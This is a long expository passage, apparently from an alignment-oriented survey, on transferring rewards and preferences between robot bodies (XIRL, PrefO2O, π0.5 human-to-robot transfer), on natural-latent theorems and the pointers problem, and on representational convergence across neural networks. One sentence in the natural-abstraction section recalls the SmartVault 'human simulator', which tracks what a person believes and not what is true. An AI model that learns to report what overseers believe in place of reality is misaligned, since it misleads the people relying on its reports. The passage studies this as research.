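XIRL assumes that every video ends in success. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) dropped this assumption in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*. They used the same sweeping task and added random actions to well-trained policies, so the recordings ended with anywhere from zero to all three blocks in the zone. They trained each reward on 200 recordings from each of three bodies and tested it on the medium stick.

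XIRL's performance collapsed. The medium stick didn't get any blocks close to the zone, even though the researchers had supplied correct images of the finished task for computing g, so the encoder was probably at fault. Cycle-consistency tends to match the ends of all the videos with one another, which makes the last moments of a failed attempt look like success. Consistent with this, the learned reward rose at the end of a failed run. A nurse's recordings would cause the same problem, since some of her patients are still uncomfortable at the end of the night.

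Mattson and colleagues then tried to improve performance by using judgements of quality. One version fitted a reward directly to 5,000 comparisons between pairs of recordings, as in RLHF. Another sorted the recordings into 18 groups by quality and applied cycle-consistency only within each group, so that it matched failures with similar failures. Both versions recovered much of the lost performance, though neither did as well as XIRL with good demonstrations. An embedding learned from rankings of three recordings at a time did poorly, despite using far more judgements.

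They also checked how often each reward put two new recordings of the medium stick in the right order:

| Reward | Pairs in the right order | Policy trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful demonstrations only | 84% | Best of the learned rewards |
| XIRL, mixed demonstrations | 75% | No block close to the zone |
| Pairwise comparisons | 85% | Good, but little incentive to fetch a third block |
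| Groups by quality | 71% | Good, slightly behind pairwise comparisons |
| Rankings of three | 67% | Poor |

XIRL with mixed demonstrations ranked more pairs correctly than the version with groups, but its policy was useless. A reward can be accurate for most recordings but wrong in a few situations that matter a great deal in training. If the care robot's designers found that a learned comfort score agreed with 75% of the nurse's rankings of old recordings, they would still have little idea how the robot would behave.

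The "human" judgements in this study came from a program that read the true reward. The study shows that accurate judgements can repair the embedding, but it doesn't test whether people would provide them. Such a program couldn't judge comfort, because comfort has no true reward to read.

### Carrying preferences to another robot

A person's reason for preferring one recording of a robot to another, such as a dislike of wasted movement, may also apply to other tasks and robots. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to reuse such preferences so that nobody has to judge a new robot.

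The method starts with 100 human judgements for each of a few source tasks. In each judgement, a person compares two short recordings and decides which is better or that they are equally good. An encoder turns the recordings A and B into vectors z_A and z_B. It has a separate input layer for each task to handle differences in sensors and commands. A second network compresses the difference Δz = z_A − z_B into a *preference vector*. Training gives the preference vectors from all the source tasks a similar average and spread, while ensuring that they still predict which recording the person preferred.

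The new robot's recordings have no human judgements, so the program borrows them by *optimal transport*, a method for matching one set of points to another at the lowest cost. It looks for weights T that minimise

Σ |d(xᵢ, xₖ) − d(yⱼ, yₗ)|² · Tᵢⱼ · Tₖₗ, summed over i, j, k and l

where x stands for the source preference vectors, y for the new ones and d for the distance between two vectors. Tᵢⱼ is the strength of the match between source pair i and new pair j. The cost is low when source pairs that are far apart have matches that are also far apart. Each new pair then gets its label by a weighted vote. If 60% of the weight comes from source pairs in which the first recording won, and the rest is split between the other two outcomes, the program labels the first recording as better, with a confidence of 0.6. It multiplies this by a second factor that falls when the new pair is unlike anything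 in the source data. When the second network reconstructs the new difference exactly as badly as it does the average source difference, this factor is e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and the label counts for 0.22.

Distances alone can't always distinguish better from worse. Swapping A and B reverses both the sign of Δz and the correct label. If the preference vectors change sign in the same way and the new sample contains every pair in both orders, reversing all the signs leaves every distance unchanged. A matching that gets every label wrong then fits the distances as well as the correct one. The mirror-image policies in Fickinger and colleagues' work arose in the same way. The borrowed labels in Wang and colleagues' experiments were good enough to train successful policies, so real samples are presumably asymmetric enough for the correct matching to fit better.

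Most experiments used simulated robot arms from two task collections, Meta-World and Robosuite. When the source and target tasks came from the same collection, PrefO2O matched and sometimes beat methods trained on the true reward. When the judgements came from the other collection's robot, success fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points. An earlier transport method that compared raw states and commands did much worse, and its labels lost most of their accuracy. On a physical arm, PrefO2O's policies stacked a cube in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 of 10 and 1 of 10 for the earlier method. These trials mainly tested transfer from simulation to hardware.

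Wang and colleagues also examined what the preference vectors represent. The more strongly a vector favoured a recording, the more progress towards the object that recording tended to show. The link with a direct path was weaker but still clear, and the link with smooth motion was weakest. Individual matches also look sensible. One pair of recordings from a sweeping task matched a pair from a window-closing task because the better recording in each approached its target more efficiently. Another sweeping pair matched a door-opening pair, where the recordings differed in whether the arm engaged the object at all.

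People supplied the source judgements, but a program graded the borrowed labels by comparing them with the true task reward. If a judge liked a calmer motion that scored slightly lower, a label that captured her taste would count as an error. The method also assumes that the old and new tasks are related. Wang and colleagues say that transferring preferences about qualities that none of the source tasks involve remains an open challenge. If all the source judgements were about drawers and windows, a robot would have no guidance on how to touch a patient's skin.

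### From human hands to robot grippers

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, transferred behaviour from people to robots without a separate reward. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. The researchers fine-tuned such a model, π0.5, on an even mix of robot recordings and human recordings. People wore a camera on the head and, in most experiments, one on each wrist, while software tracked 17 points on each hand. The researchers treated the position of the palm and two fingers as the position of a robot's gripper. It is hard to estimate from video how far a hand is open, so the model learned when to open and close the gripper only from robot data.

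In each of four tasks, only the human recordings covered some new element:

| Task | New element | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting spice bottles on a rack | Kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | Bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the share of successful runs, the third gives the share of items in the right place, and the last gives sorting accuracy. The egg experiment comes closest to transferring a preference rather than a skill. The robot data showed how to put eggs in a carton, but not which carton to use for each color. The robot learned the arbitrary rule that white eggs go in the left carton and brown ones in the right from about five hours of recordings of human hands.

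The transfer depended on the model's earlier training. A model with little or no earlier robot training gained nothing from the human recordings, which may even have done some harm on the dresser task. The gains appeared after training on a wide range of scenes and tasks, and grew when that training included other kinds of robot. Adding wrist cameras helped with the table and dresser tasks but not with the spice or egg tasks.

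Kareer and colleagues also compared human recordings with a similar amount of data from the target robot itself. For the eggs and the dresser, the human recordings were nearly as good. For clearing the table, the robot had to sort nine kitchen items into a trash can or a bin for dishes. It placed 25% of the items correctly with human data and 65% with data from the target robot. The paper doesn't explain why human data gave 25% here and 63% in the main experiment, or why 25% is lower than the 53% without any human data, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction is easier to trust because, in a further test on the same task, human recordings and recordings from a different robot arm both improved on the baseline, but neither matched data from the target robot.

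To find out what the model had learned from the human recordings, the researchers split its job in two for the spice and dresser tasks. One part chose the next step in words and the other carried it out. When only the first part had learned from the recordings, the robot received the right instruction but misapplied it. For example, when told to pick up a spice bottle, it might reach for one that was already on the tray. When only the second part had learned from them, the robot kept being told to pick up a bottle long after it had done so. The robot did best when both parts had learned from the recordings.

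### Levels of correspondence

These experiments match two bodies at different levels of abstraction. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) ranks such levels by how close they are to physical movement. The most abstract level is the meaning of the task and how far it has progressed, which is what XIRL uses. The next is the motion of objects. For instance, a program can follow points on a cup in a human video and have the robot move its own cup along the same path. Descriptions of the robot's joints and limbs are closer to movement, and contact and force are the closest.

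Abstract descriptions transfer easily but leave more for the robot to work out. "Turn the patient onto his side" applies to any body but specifies no movement. A path for the patient's shoulder narrows the choice, but it doesn't specify where the gripper should go or how hard it should press. Recording the nurse's grip force would fill that gap, but the same force might be wrong for the robot. Domae and colleagues point out that the same tactile signal can mean a different contact on another robot, depending on where the sensor sits and how it measures. The same command to move slightly forward can also produce a different pressure. Some researchers are trying to align touch readings between bodies, but force data vary across robots and are difficult to collect at scale.

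The survey also sorted 21 groups of methods by the main work still needed on a new robot. Safe stopping and recovery after a failure was not the main remaining work for any group. Domae and colleagues conclude that it has not yet become a central topic of this research, not that the problem is solved. The sorting took some judgement, and the three researchers who did it often disagreed.

Transfer can fail even between similar bodies. *UniLatent* (2026) reports transfers between three seven-joint robot arms with similar grippers and the same kind of commands. A policy that succeeded in 80–97% of attempts on its original arm succeeded in 0–5% on the other two, mainly because the camera now showed a different robot. The remedy was to render about 110,000 pairs of simulated images, one of each arm in the same pose, and train an encoder to represent both images the same way. Average success on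 the new arms then rose to 76%. This works when engineers have a digital model of both bodies and the same pose makes sense for each.

Ai, Christensen and Su (2026), in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, distinguish *motion-level* transfer, in which the new body keeps the same motion or contacts, from *strategy-level* transfer, in which it reaches the same goal by other means. For example, one robot may unfold a garment by shaking it, while another that can't move fast enough has to unfold it step by step. They argue that calling a robot "unseen" gives little information about how hard the transfer was unless one also knows how it differs from the robots in training.

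The care robot needs strategy-level transfer because it can't copy a nurse's two-armed turn. XIRL's experiment comes closest of those above, since a gripper and a long stick sweep a floor in quite different ways. But the new bodies in XIRL found their strategies by trial and error. A robot can't practise that way on a sick person, and practising in simulation would require a simulated patient that reacts correctly to bad handling.

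### From sorted eggs to human values

How much do these results say about whether human values transfer? It depends partly on what the researchers counted as success.

| Work | What counted as success |
|---|---|
| Zakka and colleagues; Mattson and colleagues | Debris in the zone |
| Wang and colleagues | Task completed; for a simulated walker, total reward |
| Kareer and colleagues | Bottles, jewellery, kitchen items and eggs in the right place |
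| *UniLatent* | Final position of a lid, a cup or a ball |

Nearly all of these are visible at the end of the task, and the tasks are short. UniLatent's simulated arms had less than eight seconds (500 control steps at 66 steps per second). None of the tests measured gentleness, privacy or consent.

UniLatent's box-closing test counts only the final angle of the hinge, so a robot that slammed the lid would pass just as well as one that lowered it carefully. Better scoring could fix the test, but the methods themselves would still have trouble with gentleness, because they work across bodies by ignoring differences between them, including speed. Temporal cycle-consistency matches a slow video to a fast one frame by frame, which it must do for a gripper to learn from a long stick. A video of a nurse easing a patient's leg down onto a pillow and one of her letting it drop would show much the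 same positions, so the encoder could easily treat them as the same progress. XIRL's reward even favours the drop, since it penalises every step spent away from the goal. PrefO2O can in principle represent pace, but of the three properties it measured, smoothness is the closest to gentleness and had the weakest link with preference.

Respecting someone's privacy often doesn't visibly change the scene. If a nurse wearing a head camera turns away while a patient undresses, the camera records a wall, and a score for finished tasks would not reward a robot for looking away too. XIRL's reward can't reflect consent either, because it scores one image at a time. PrefO2O's reward covers a short window of recent steps, so it could reflect a refusal only if the refusal fell within that window and the robot's sensors detected it.

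A defender of this work could reply that every field starts with tasks it can score, and that the newer methods don't depend on end states. People who compare two recordings can prefer one for any reason they can see, including how gently the robot moved. The egg experiment shows that even an arbitrary human convention can transfer from hands to grippers. This is a reasonable case for optimism about transferring values that show in the arrangement of a room, such as tidiness. These experiments are hardly evidence either way about gentleness, because none of them tried to transfer it.

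Researchers could use existing technology to test whether a preference for gentleness transfers between robot arms. People would compare recordings of one arm closing lids, some gently and some with a bang, though every lid ends up shut. A program could then transfer their preferences to an arm with a different weight and grip, and the researchers could measure how much force the new arm uses to close each lid. They would also need to ask people whether the new arm seemed gentle, since the right force for one lid might be too much for another.

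## When two agents' concepts are guaranteed to translate

The lid experiment would show whether one preference survived one change of arm. Predicting which concepts can survive a change of body would take a theory, and any such theory has to deal with a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions about the world with completely different inner variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) calls this indeterminacy and cites a 1975 article by Quine.

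*Why Care About Natural Latents?* (Wentworth, 2024) describes the problem in terms of betting. Two agents, Alice and Bob, offer roughly the same odds on anything they can both observe, but the hidden structures they use to explain their observations may have nothing in common. A nurse and a care robot might agree on the odds that a patient will press the call button before dawn. The nurse would reach those odds by thinking about pain, and the robot by using patterns in heat and movement that she has no word for.

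In practice, translation often works. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before hearing it. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar representations. Wentworth and Lorell ask under what conditions translation *has* to work.

### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models include at least two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, such as two patches of one photograph. Each model also explains the observables using a *latent variable*, Λ, which nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell use three conditions.

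The first is agreement on observables. Alice and Bob must give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.

The second is *mediation*. A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if it explains everything that connects them:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

For instance, if a die has an unknown bias, early rolls help predict later ones, but only through what they reveal about the bias. Given the bias, the rolls are independent.

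The third is *redundancy*. A latent is redundant if each observable determines it alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its picture, because any one patch shows it. The approximate version is

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each i

where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after someone has seen Xᵢ. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

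A *natural latent* satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The temperature is redundant because any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of it. It also mediates because, given the temperature, the detailed motions of the molecules in two chunks that are far enough apart are independent of each other.

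Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value, so the interesting cases are nearly all approximate. An earlier, looser definition did not require the latent to be a function of the observables. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that a strict natural latent exists whenever a loose one does, but withdrew it because of a fatal flaw. How much the strict definition excludes is therefore still an open question.

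### The two theorems

The first theorem is that any mediator determines every redundant variable. The mediator must contain all the information X₁ and X₂ share, and a redundant variable is part of that information.

The proof is short in the exact case. Let C be the redundant variable, so that C = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these are the same variable, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it has just one possible value. Each value of Λ therefore fixes the value of C. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives another algebraic proof, while Wentworth and Lorell use diagrams. Their version also covers approximation:

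H(C | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ, and ε_red is the redundancy error.

Their worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The two medians nearly always match unless the bias is close to one half, and the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. According to the theorem, the bias determines Carol's median to within about 0.12 bits. The true bound is half that, because the first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts.

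Suppose Alice's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and she wants a guarantee that it is a function of Bob's latent, whichever mediator he uses. By the first theorem, a natural latent is sufficient. The second theorem shows that it is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂, or he could use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the definition of redundancy. It also follows that if Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other.

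The theorem has to assume that Alice's latent mediates. As a commenter noted in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a latent that never changes is a function of everything, so without this assumption it would count as perfectly translatable. But the first theorem doesn't need Alice's concept to mediate. The robot's latent will contain the nurse's concept of warmth if that concept is redundant and the robot's latent accounts for everything the observables have in common.

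De Blanc's map between state models always produces a translation, though not necessarily a good one. These theorems give conditions under which a good translation must exist, but they don't produce it. Wentworth and Lorell say the agents still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

### When the observables come from two bodies

Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X₁ and X₂ as two parts of the world, separate in space or time. The following application to different bodies is not in their paper. Let X₁ be everything the nurse senses, let X₂ be everything the robot's sensors register, and let C be a concept that the nurse cares about. If the robot's latent Λ mediates between them, then

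H(C | Λ) ≤ ε_med + H(C | X₁) + H(C | X₂)

This bound is small only if the nurse and the robot could each work out C without the other. "The room is cold" meets this condition, because she feels the cold on her skin and the robot's thermal camera detects it from the walls. The sweetness of tea does not, because she can taste the sugar in a cup, but sweetened and unsweetened cups look the same to the camera. If half of all cups are sweet, the camera's images leave one bit of uncertainty about whether a given cup has sugar. The robot could have a latent for the tea's warmth that explains every connection between her sensations and its images but contains no information about sugar. Sweetness might qualify if the robot had registered someone adding the sugar, since X₂ covers everything its sensors have recorded and not just the latest image.

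Most concepts lie somewhere between these two. Suppose C is a yes-or-no question with even odds, such as whether the patient is asleep, and an observer gets it wrong with probability e in either direction. The remaining uncertainty is

H(C | X) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

which is about 0.08 bits for an error of 1% and 0.47 bits for an error of 10%. The table gives the resulting bound if the robot's latent mediates exactly.

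| Nurse's error | Robot's error | Bound on H(C \| Λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 1% | 1% | 0.16 bits |
| 0 | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 10% | 10% | 0.94 bits |

The whole question contains only 1 bit, so the last row guarantees almost nothing. The guarantee in the third row can't be improved, because the robot may use its raw readings as its latent, and these leave exactly 0.47 bits of uncertainty. More readings help if their errors are independent. For example, three readings, each with a 10% error rate, leave about 0.14 bits. But if a thick blanket caused one wrong camera reading, it will probably cause another.

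A robot can also nearly meet the redundancy condition while being unable to detect a rare harm. Suppose the patient falls out of bed on one night in a hundred. The uncertainty about whether a fall happened is only 0.08 bits before anyone checks. A robot that can't detect falls at all therefore meets the condition as closely as a sensor with a 1% error rate on a question with two equally likely answers, and the robot's latent could leave falls out entirely. For rare harms, the share of the original uncertainty that remains would be a better measure. It is 8% for the sensor and 100% for the robot.

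Agreement on observables is the condition that changes most with a second body. The nurse and the robot must assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂. She needs to predict what the camera will show when she feels cold, and the robot needs to predict what she will feel when its image goes dark. It isn't enough for each to predict their own senses. Suppose she feels warm half the time and the image is bright half the time. A robot that pairs bright images with warmth and one that pairs them with cold could predict their own images equally well, yet they would translate "warm" in opposite ways. As in the mirror-image corridor, something has to break the tie, in this case knowledge of which sensations go with which readings.

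The nurse and the robot can't exchange senses, but she can say what she feels while the robot displays its readings. In effect, X₁ then consists of her reports, so the concept has to be recoverable from them. That should be easy enough for the concept of cold and harder for a vague sense that something is wrong with a patient.

The theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they don't always tolerate small disagreements between the agents' predictions. An earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024), describes how the result may fail when an agent gives a little weight to a further possibility, even if its predictions barely change. A version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs avoids this problem, but it requires both agents to observe the same data, which a nurse and a robot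 don't.

This limits an attractive use of the theorems that a commenter proposed in the discussion of the paper. A human and an AI could agree in advance on their predictions about some future observations, and the AI could then make those observations alone. If the AI's latent mediated and the human's concept was redundant, people could in principle read the concept off the AI's latent without observing anything themselves, so the nurse could sleep while the robot kept watch. A co-author replied that the weakness over agreement would likely cause trouble in this kind of updating. The commenter had already noted another obstacle, that people often care about things that typical sensors come nowhere near determining.

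### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Theorems can't show how many concepts meet these conditions or whether real minds use them. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the empirical claim that the world contains compact summaries, useful for prediction, which a wide variety of minds will tend to arrive at.

Natural latents are good candidates for such summaries, for two reasons that Wentworth and Lorell give. First, a natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains at least the same information. A system with limited capacity that predicts one part of the world from another would therefore benefit from keeping it. Second, a natural latent contains everything that is redundant across the observables, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input.

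*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds share concepts, they do so almost entirely because the minds are alike. It compares two systems that differ only in their cameras, one colour and the other black-and-white. The system with the colour camera may form a concept of blue, but the other won't. The essay adds that minds must also have similar environments, limits and goals. In its example, two systems change the colours of pixels on a 6 × 6 board. One earns points for a black top half and a white bottom half, and the other for a white rim and a black centre. The first has a use for "top half" but none for "rim". The essay concludes that if the hypothesis applies only to systems that are alike in all these ways, it is close to the claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

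A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that systems need roughly the same environment but not the same sensors. The more their sensors differ, the more capable they have to be before their concepts converge. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. That is true, but people developed these concepts by adding to X₁, building instruments that turn radio waves into something they can see or hear. A care robot could extend its senses too, but it has no instrument that detects itches.

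Another commenter mentioned Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and learned to speak using her other senses. Speech is a good case for the hypothesis because it produces vibrations a hand can feel as well as sounds an ear can hear. Keller's example is weaker evidence about comfort, because she still had a human body that could be cold, hungry or in pain.

The defender said it would count as evidence against the hypothesis if highly capable, general-purpose systems in the same environment failed to converge because their goals or limits differed. The hypothesis also predicts that agents draw on a definite set of concepts, not a continuum in which each agent's "tree" differs slightly from the next one's. Less capable agents may each use only part of the set.

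A third commenter replied to the pixel example that if both systems play on the same board, each has to predict the other's moves, so the first system has a use for "rim". A robot that works beside a nurse would likewise have a use for her concept of comfort in predicting what she will do next. But her behaviour depends on whether she *believes* the patient is comfortable. A robot could learn to track that belief very well and still miss the pain she overlooks, as the human simulator did in the SmartVault.

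### The pointers problem

Wentworth's earlier essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why translation matters so much for values. The things people value, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, are latent variables in their models of the world. Yet like the owner of the SmartVault, people want the actual things. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even though they may never find out.

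It is hard to say what the actual things are. A value is a function of variables in a human model, and some of those variables may correspond to nothing outside it. Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. Similarly, a seventeenth-century physician might have told the care robot to keep the patient's four humours in balance. The robot couldn't do this, because the humours don't exist. It could aim at whatever the physician hoped the balance would achieve, but it would be guessing what he would have wanted if he had known better.

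An AI can therefore plan with the human's model, which may make bad predictions, or with its own, in which the variables that people care about may be undefined. Asking people to rank its possible actions doesn't avoid this choice, because the actions may not fit into their model. The essay's example is asking people of an earlier age about genetic engineering.

Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. Solving it requires determining which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. He thinks a solution exists for some concepts. Trees, for example, follow a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern.

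Natural latents give a condition under which concepts like "tree" translate between agents. If a human concept is redundant over observables that both agents predict in the same way, it corresponds to a function of any latent that explains how those observables are connected. The happiness of ghosts doesn't meet this condition, as it shouldn't, because no observation determines it. But a missing person's happiness doesn't meet it either if neither agent has any news of them, even though people have good reason to care about it.

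### Whether value concepts qualify

Few of the published examples concern anything close to human values. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs, teacups, biased coins and trees as examples, and rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, but doesn't work through any of them, so it leaves open whether they pass.

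Its readers suggested harder ones. One doubted that "chair" is natural, because rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats differ so much physically. They are alike in that one person can sit on them, which is a fact about human bodies. A robot that never sits could still learn this by watching people, if its sensors registered who sat on what. Another reader proposed "honesty", and asked whether someone who sets a poisoned ant trap is being dishonest to the ants. The trap doesn't seem dishonest, perhaps because people don't regard ants as partners in communication, and the reader worried that a superintelligent AI might regard people the same way. According to another comment, "honesty" also implies approval. If so, two agents could agree on every fact about an ambush in wartime and still disagree about whether to call it dishonest.

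A different worry, which *A Test Suite for Concepts* attributes to Charlie Steiner, is that there may be too many natural concepts close to human values, rather than too few. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if efficient learning methods favour it more strongly and if it fits more simply into an efficient description of the world. The most natural candidates should then be the ones that AI systems use. This would help predict which concept a robot forms, but the nurse may have meant a different one. "Steady pulse and temperature" is probably a simpler concept than "comfortable", and a heavily sedated patient can have a steady pulse and a sore hip.

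The theorems show that all exact natural latents over a given pair of observables contain the same information, so rival concepts can arise only from different choices of observables. Someone who defines comfort over pulse and skin temperature may get a different latent from someone who defines it over what patients say in the evening and what they say the next morning. Designers would have to choose the observables, and would thereby make part of the value judgement themselves.

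The hardest cases are those in which one agent gets no evidence at all, as when a patient in pain lies silent and still under a blanket. It may help here to separate the general concept from the particular instance, a distinction that *A Test Suite for Concepts* says needs more care. Someone who has watched a thousand rolls of a die knows its bias quite well but can't tell how it has landed under a cup. Similarly, a robot might learn from many patients what tends to cause pain and what relieves it, and still not know whether this patient is in pain tonight. The general concept could be a natural latent across many patients' records even though the robot can't infer one patient's pain from its readings. The robot would then know what the instruction to prevent pain was about, and would have a reason to wake the nurse when it couldn't tell whether the patient was in pain. This requires pain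 to show up in the robot's records often enough for it to learn the pattern, even if only through what patients say.

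## Whether systems trained on different inputs form the same concepts

The theorems about natural latents give conditions under which two agents' concepts must translate into each other, but not how often the concepts of real systems do. Researchers can study this by giving two trained neural networks the same items and comparing how each network arranges them internally. Most of this work compares networks trained on images with networks trained on text. Like the nurse and the care robot, these networks receive different kinds of information about the same world, but the networks don't act in it.

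### One reality behind every input

Huh, Cheung and colleagues started the present debate in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) by claiming that networks with different inputs are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In the analogy, images and text are two sets of shadows cast by the same events.

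Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Each extra task rules out some ways of representing the world, so few remain for a system that can do many tasks. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and more strongly as they grow, so two large networks are less likely to fit the same data in needlessly different ways.

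They also prove convergence for an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of separate events. Every sensor gives each event its own unique reading, and the system learns which readings tend to occur close together in time. For a certain family of learning methods, the best representation makes the similarity of two readings equal, up to a constant, to their *pointwise mutual information*:

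PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that two nearby moments contain a and b. The PMI is positive if a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. Since each event has exactly one reading on every sensor, the probabilities, and therefore the similarities, are the same for all sensors.

As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* points out, this result follows from the assumption about sensors. Without that assumption, systems can form different concepts. Suppose a patient spends 80% of his time lying still in comfort, 10% lying still with an itch and 10% pressing the call button. Itching and pressing occur together in 5% of pairs of nearby moments, when chance would give 1%, so their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. Comfort and pressing occur together in 2% of pairs. A thermal camera can't distinguish the two kinds of stillness, so it records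 stillness 90% of the time. Stillness and pressing occur together in 7% of pairs, when chance would give 9%, so their PMI is about −0.25. A system trained on the patient's diary would place itching close to calling for help. A system trained on the camera's data would have no separate concept of itching, and would treat stillness as a weak sign that the patient is not about to call.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that one kind of input can carry information that another cannot. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which agreement rises only up to a limit set by the information the inputs share.

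### Counting shared neighbours

To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues use pairs of images and captions. An image model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a text model does the same with each caption. For each pair i, they find the k items closest to it in the image model, N_A(i), and the k closest in the text model, N_B(i). The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

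score = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

For example, the objects could be a white mug, a blue teacup, a steel fork and a plastic spoon, with k equal to 1. In the image model, the mug and the teacup are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the fork and the spoon. The nearest neighbours are the same in the text model, except that the spoon's is the mug, perhaps because people stir tea with spoons. Three of the four objects have the same neighbour in both models, so the score is 0.75.

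The main test used 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, with k set to 10. Text models that predicted text better matched the image models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16. At that score, a text model and an image model shared 1.6 of every ten neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

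### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One is width, or how many numbers a network uses to represent an item. On several popular measures, two unrelated networks score above zero, and their score rises with the ratio of width to the number of items. The other is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by chance.

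Gröger and colleagues estimate the effect of luck by shuffling the captions, so that images no longer go with their own captions, and computing the score again. They repeat this many times and set a threshold τ that chance scores exceed at most 5% of the time. If the original score was the best over all pairs of layers, they also take the best over all pairs of layers after each shuffle. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

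s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

Suppose a small network scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.46. Both calibrated scores are about 0.07, although the large network would appear to agree much better with its partner from the raw scores alone.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and text models, using the same 1,024 items as Huh and colleagues. Most of the trend disappeared for measures that depend on the similarities between all the items. For the best known of these, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. The neighbour score was less vulnerable to begin with because its chance level, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width. The models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart the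 neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. The paper tests a measure that is global but ignores distances. It joins all the items into a *minimum spanning tree* (the shortest set of links that connects them) and counts the links that two trees share. Agreement on links generally rose with model size and exceeded chance for all 204 pairs. This may be weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems, since such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the overlap between trees mostly repeats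 the overlap between single nearest neighbours.

You et al. confirmed that distances agree much less. In one test, they gave shared links less weight the more their relative lengths differed, so that a 10% difference cut a link's weight by about 60%. The neighbour score fell to 39% of its previous value and the tree score to 35%. A stricter test was bound to lower the scores, but the advantage of larger models also shrank as the test became stricter.

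### From a thousand items to 15 million

All of these results come from about a thousand items. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this is too few to test fine distinctions. In a small collection, an item may have the same nearest neighbour in two models only because there is no better match.

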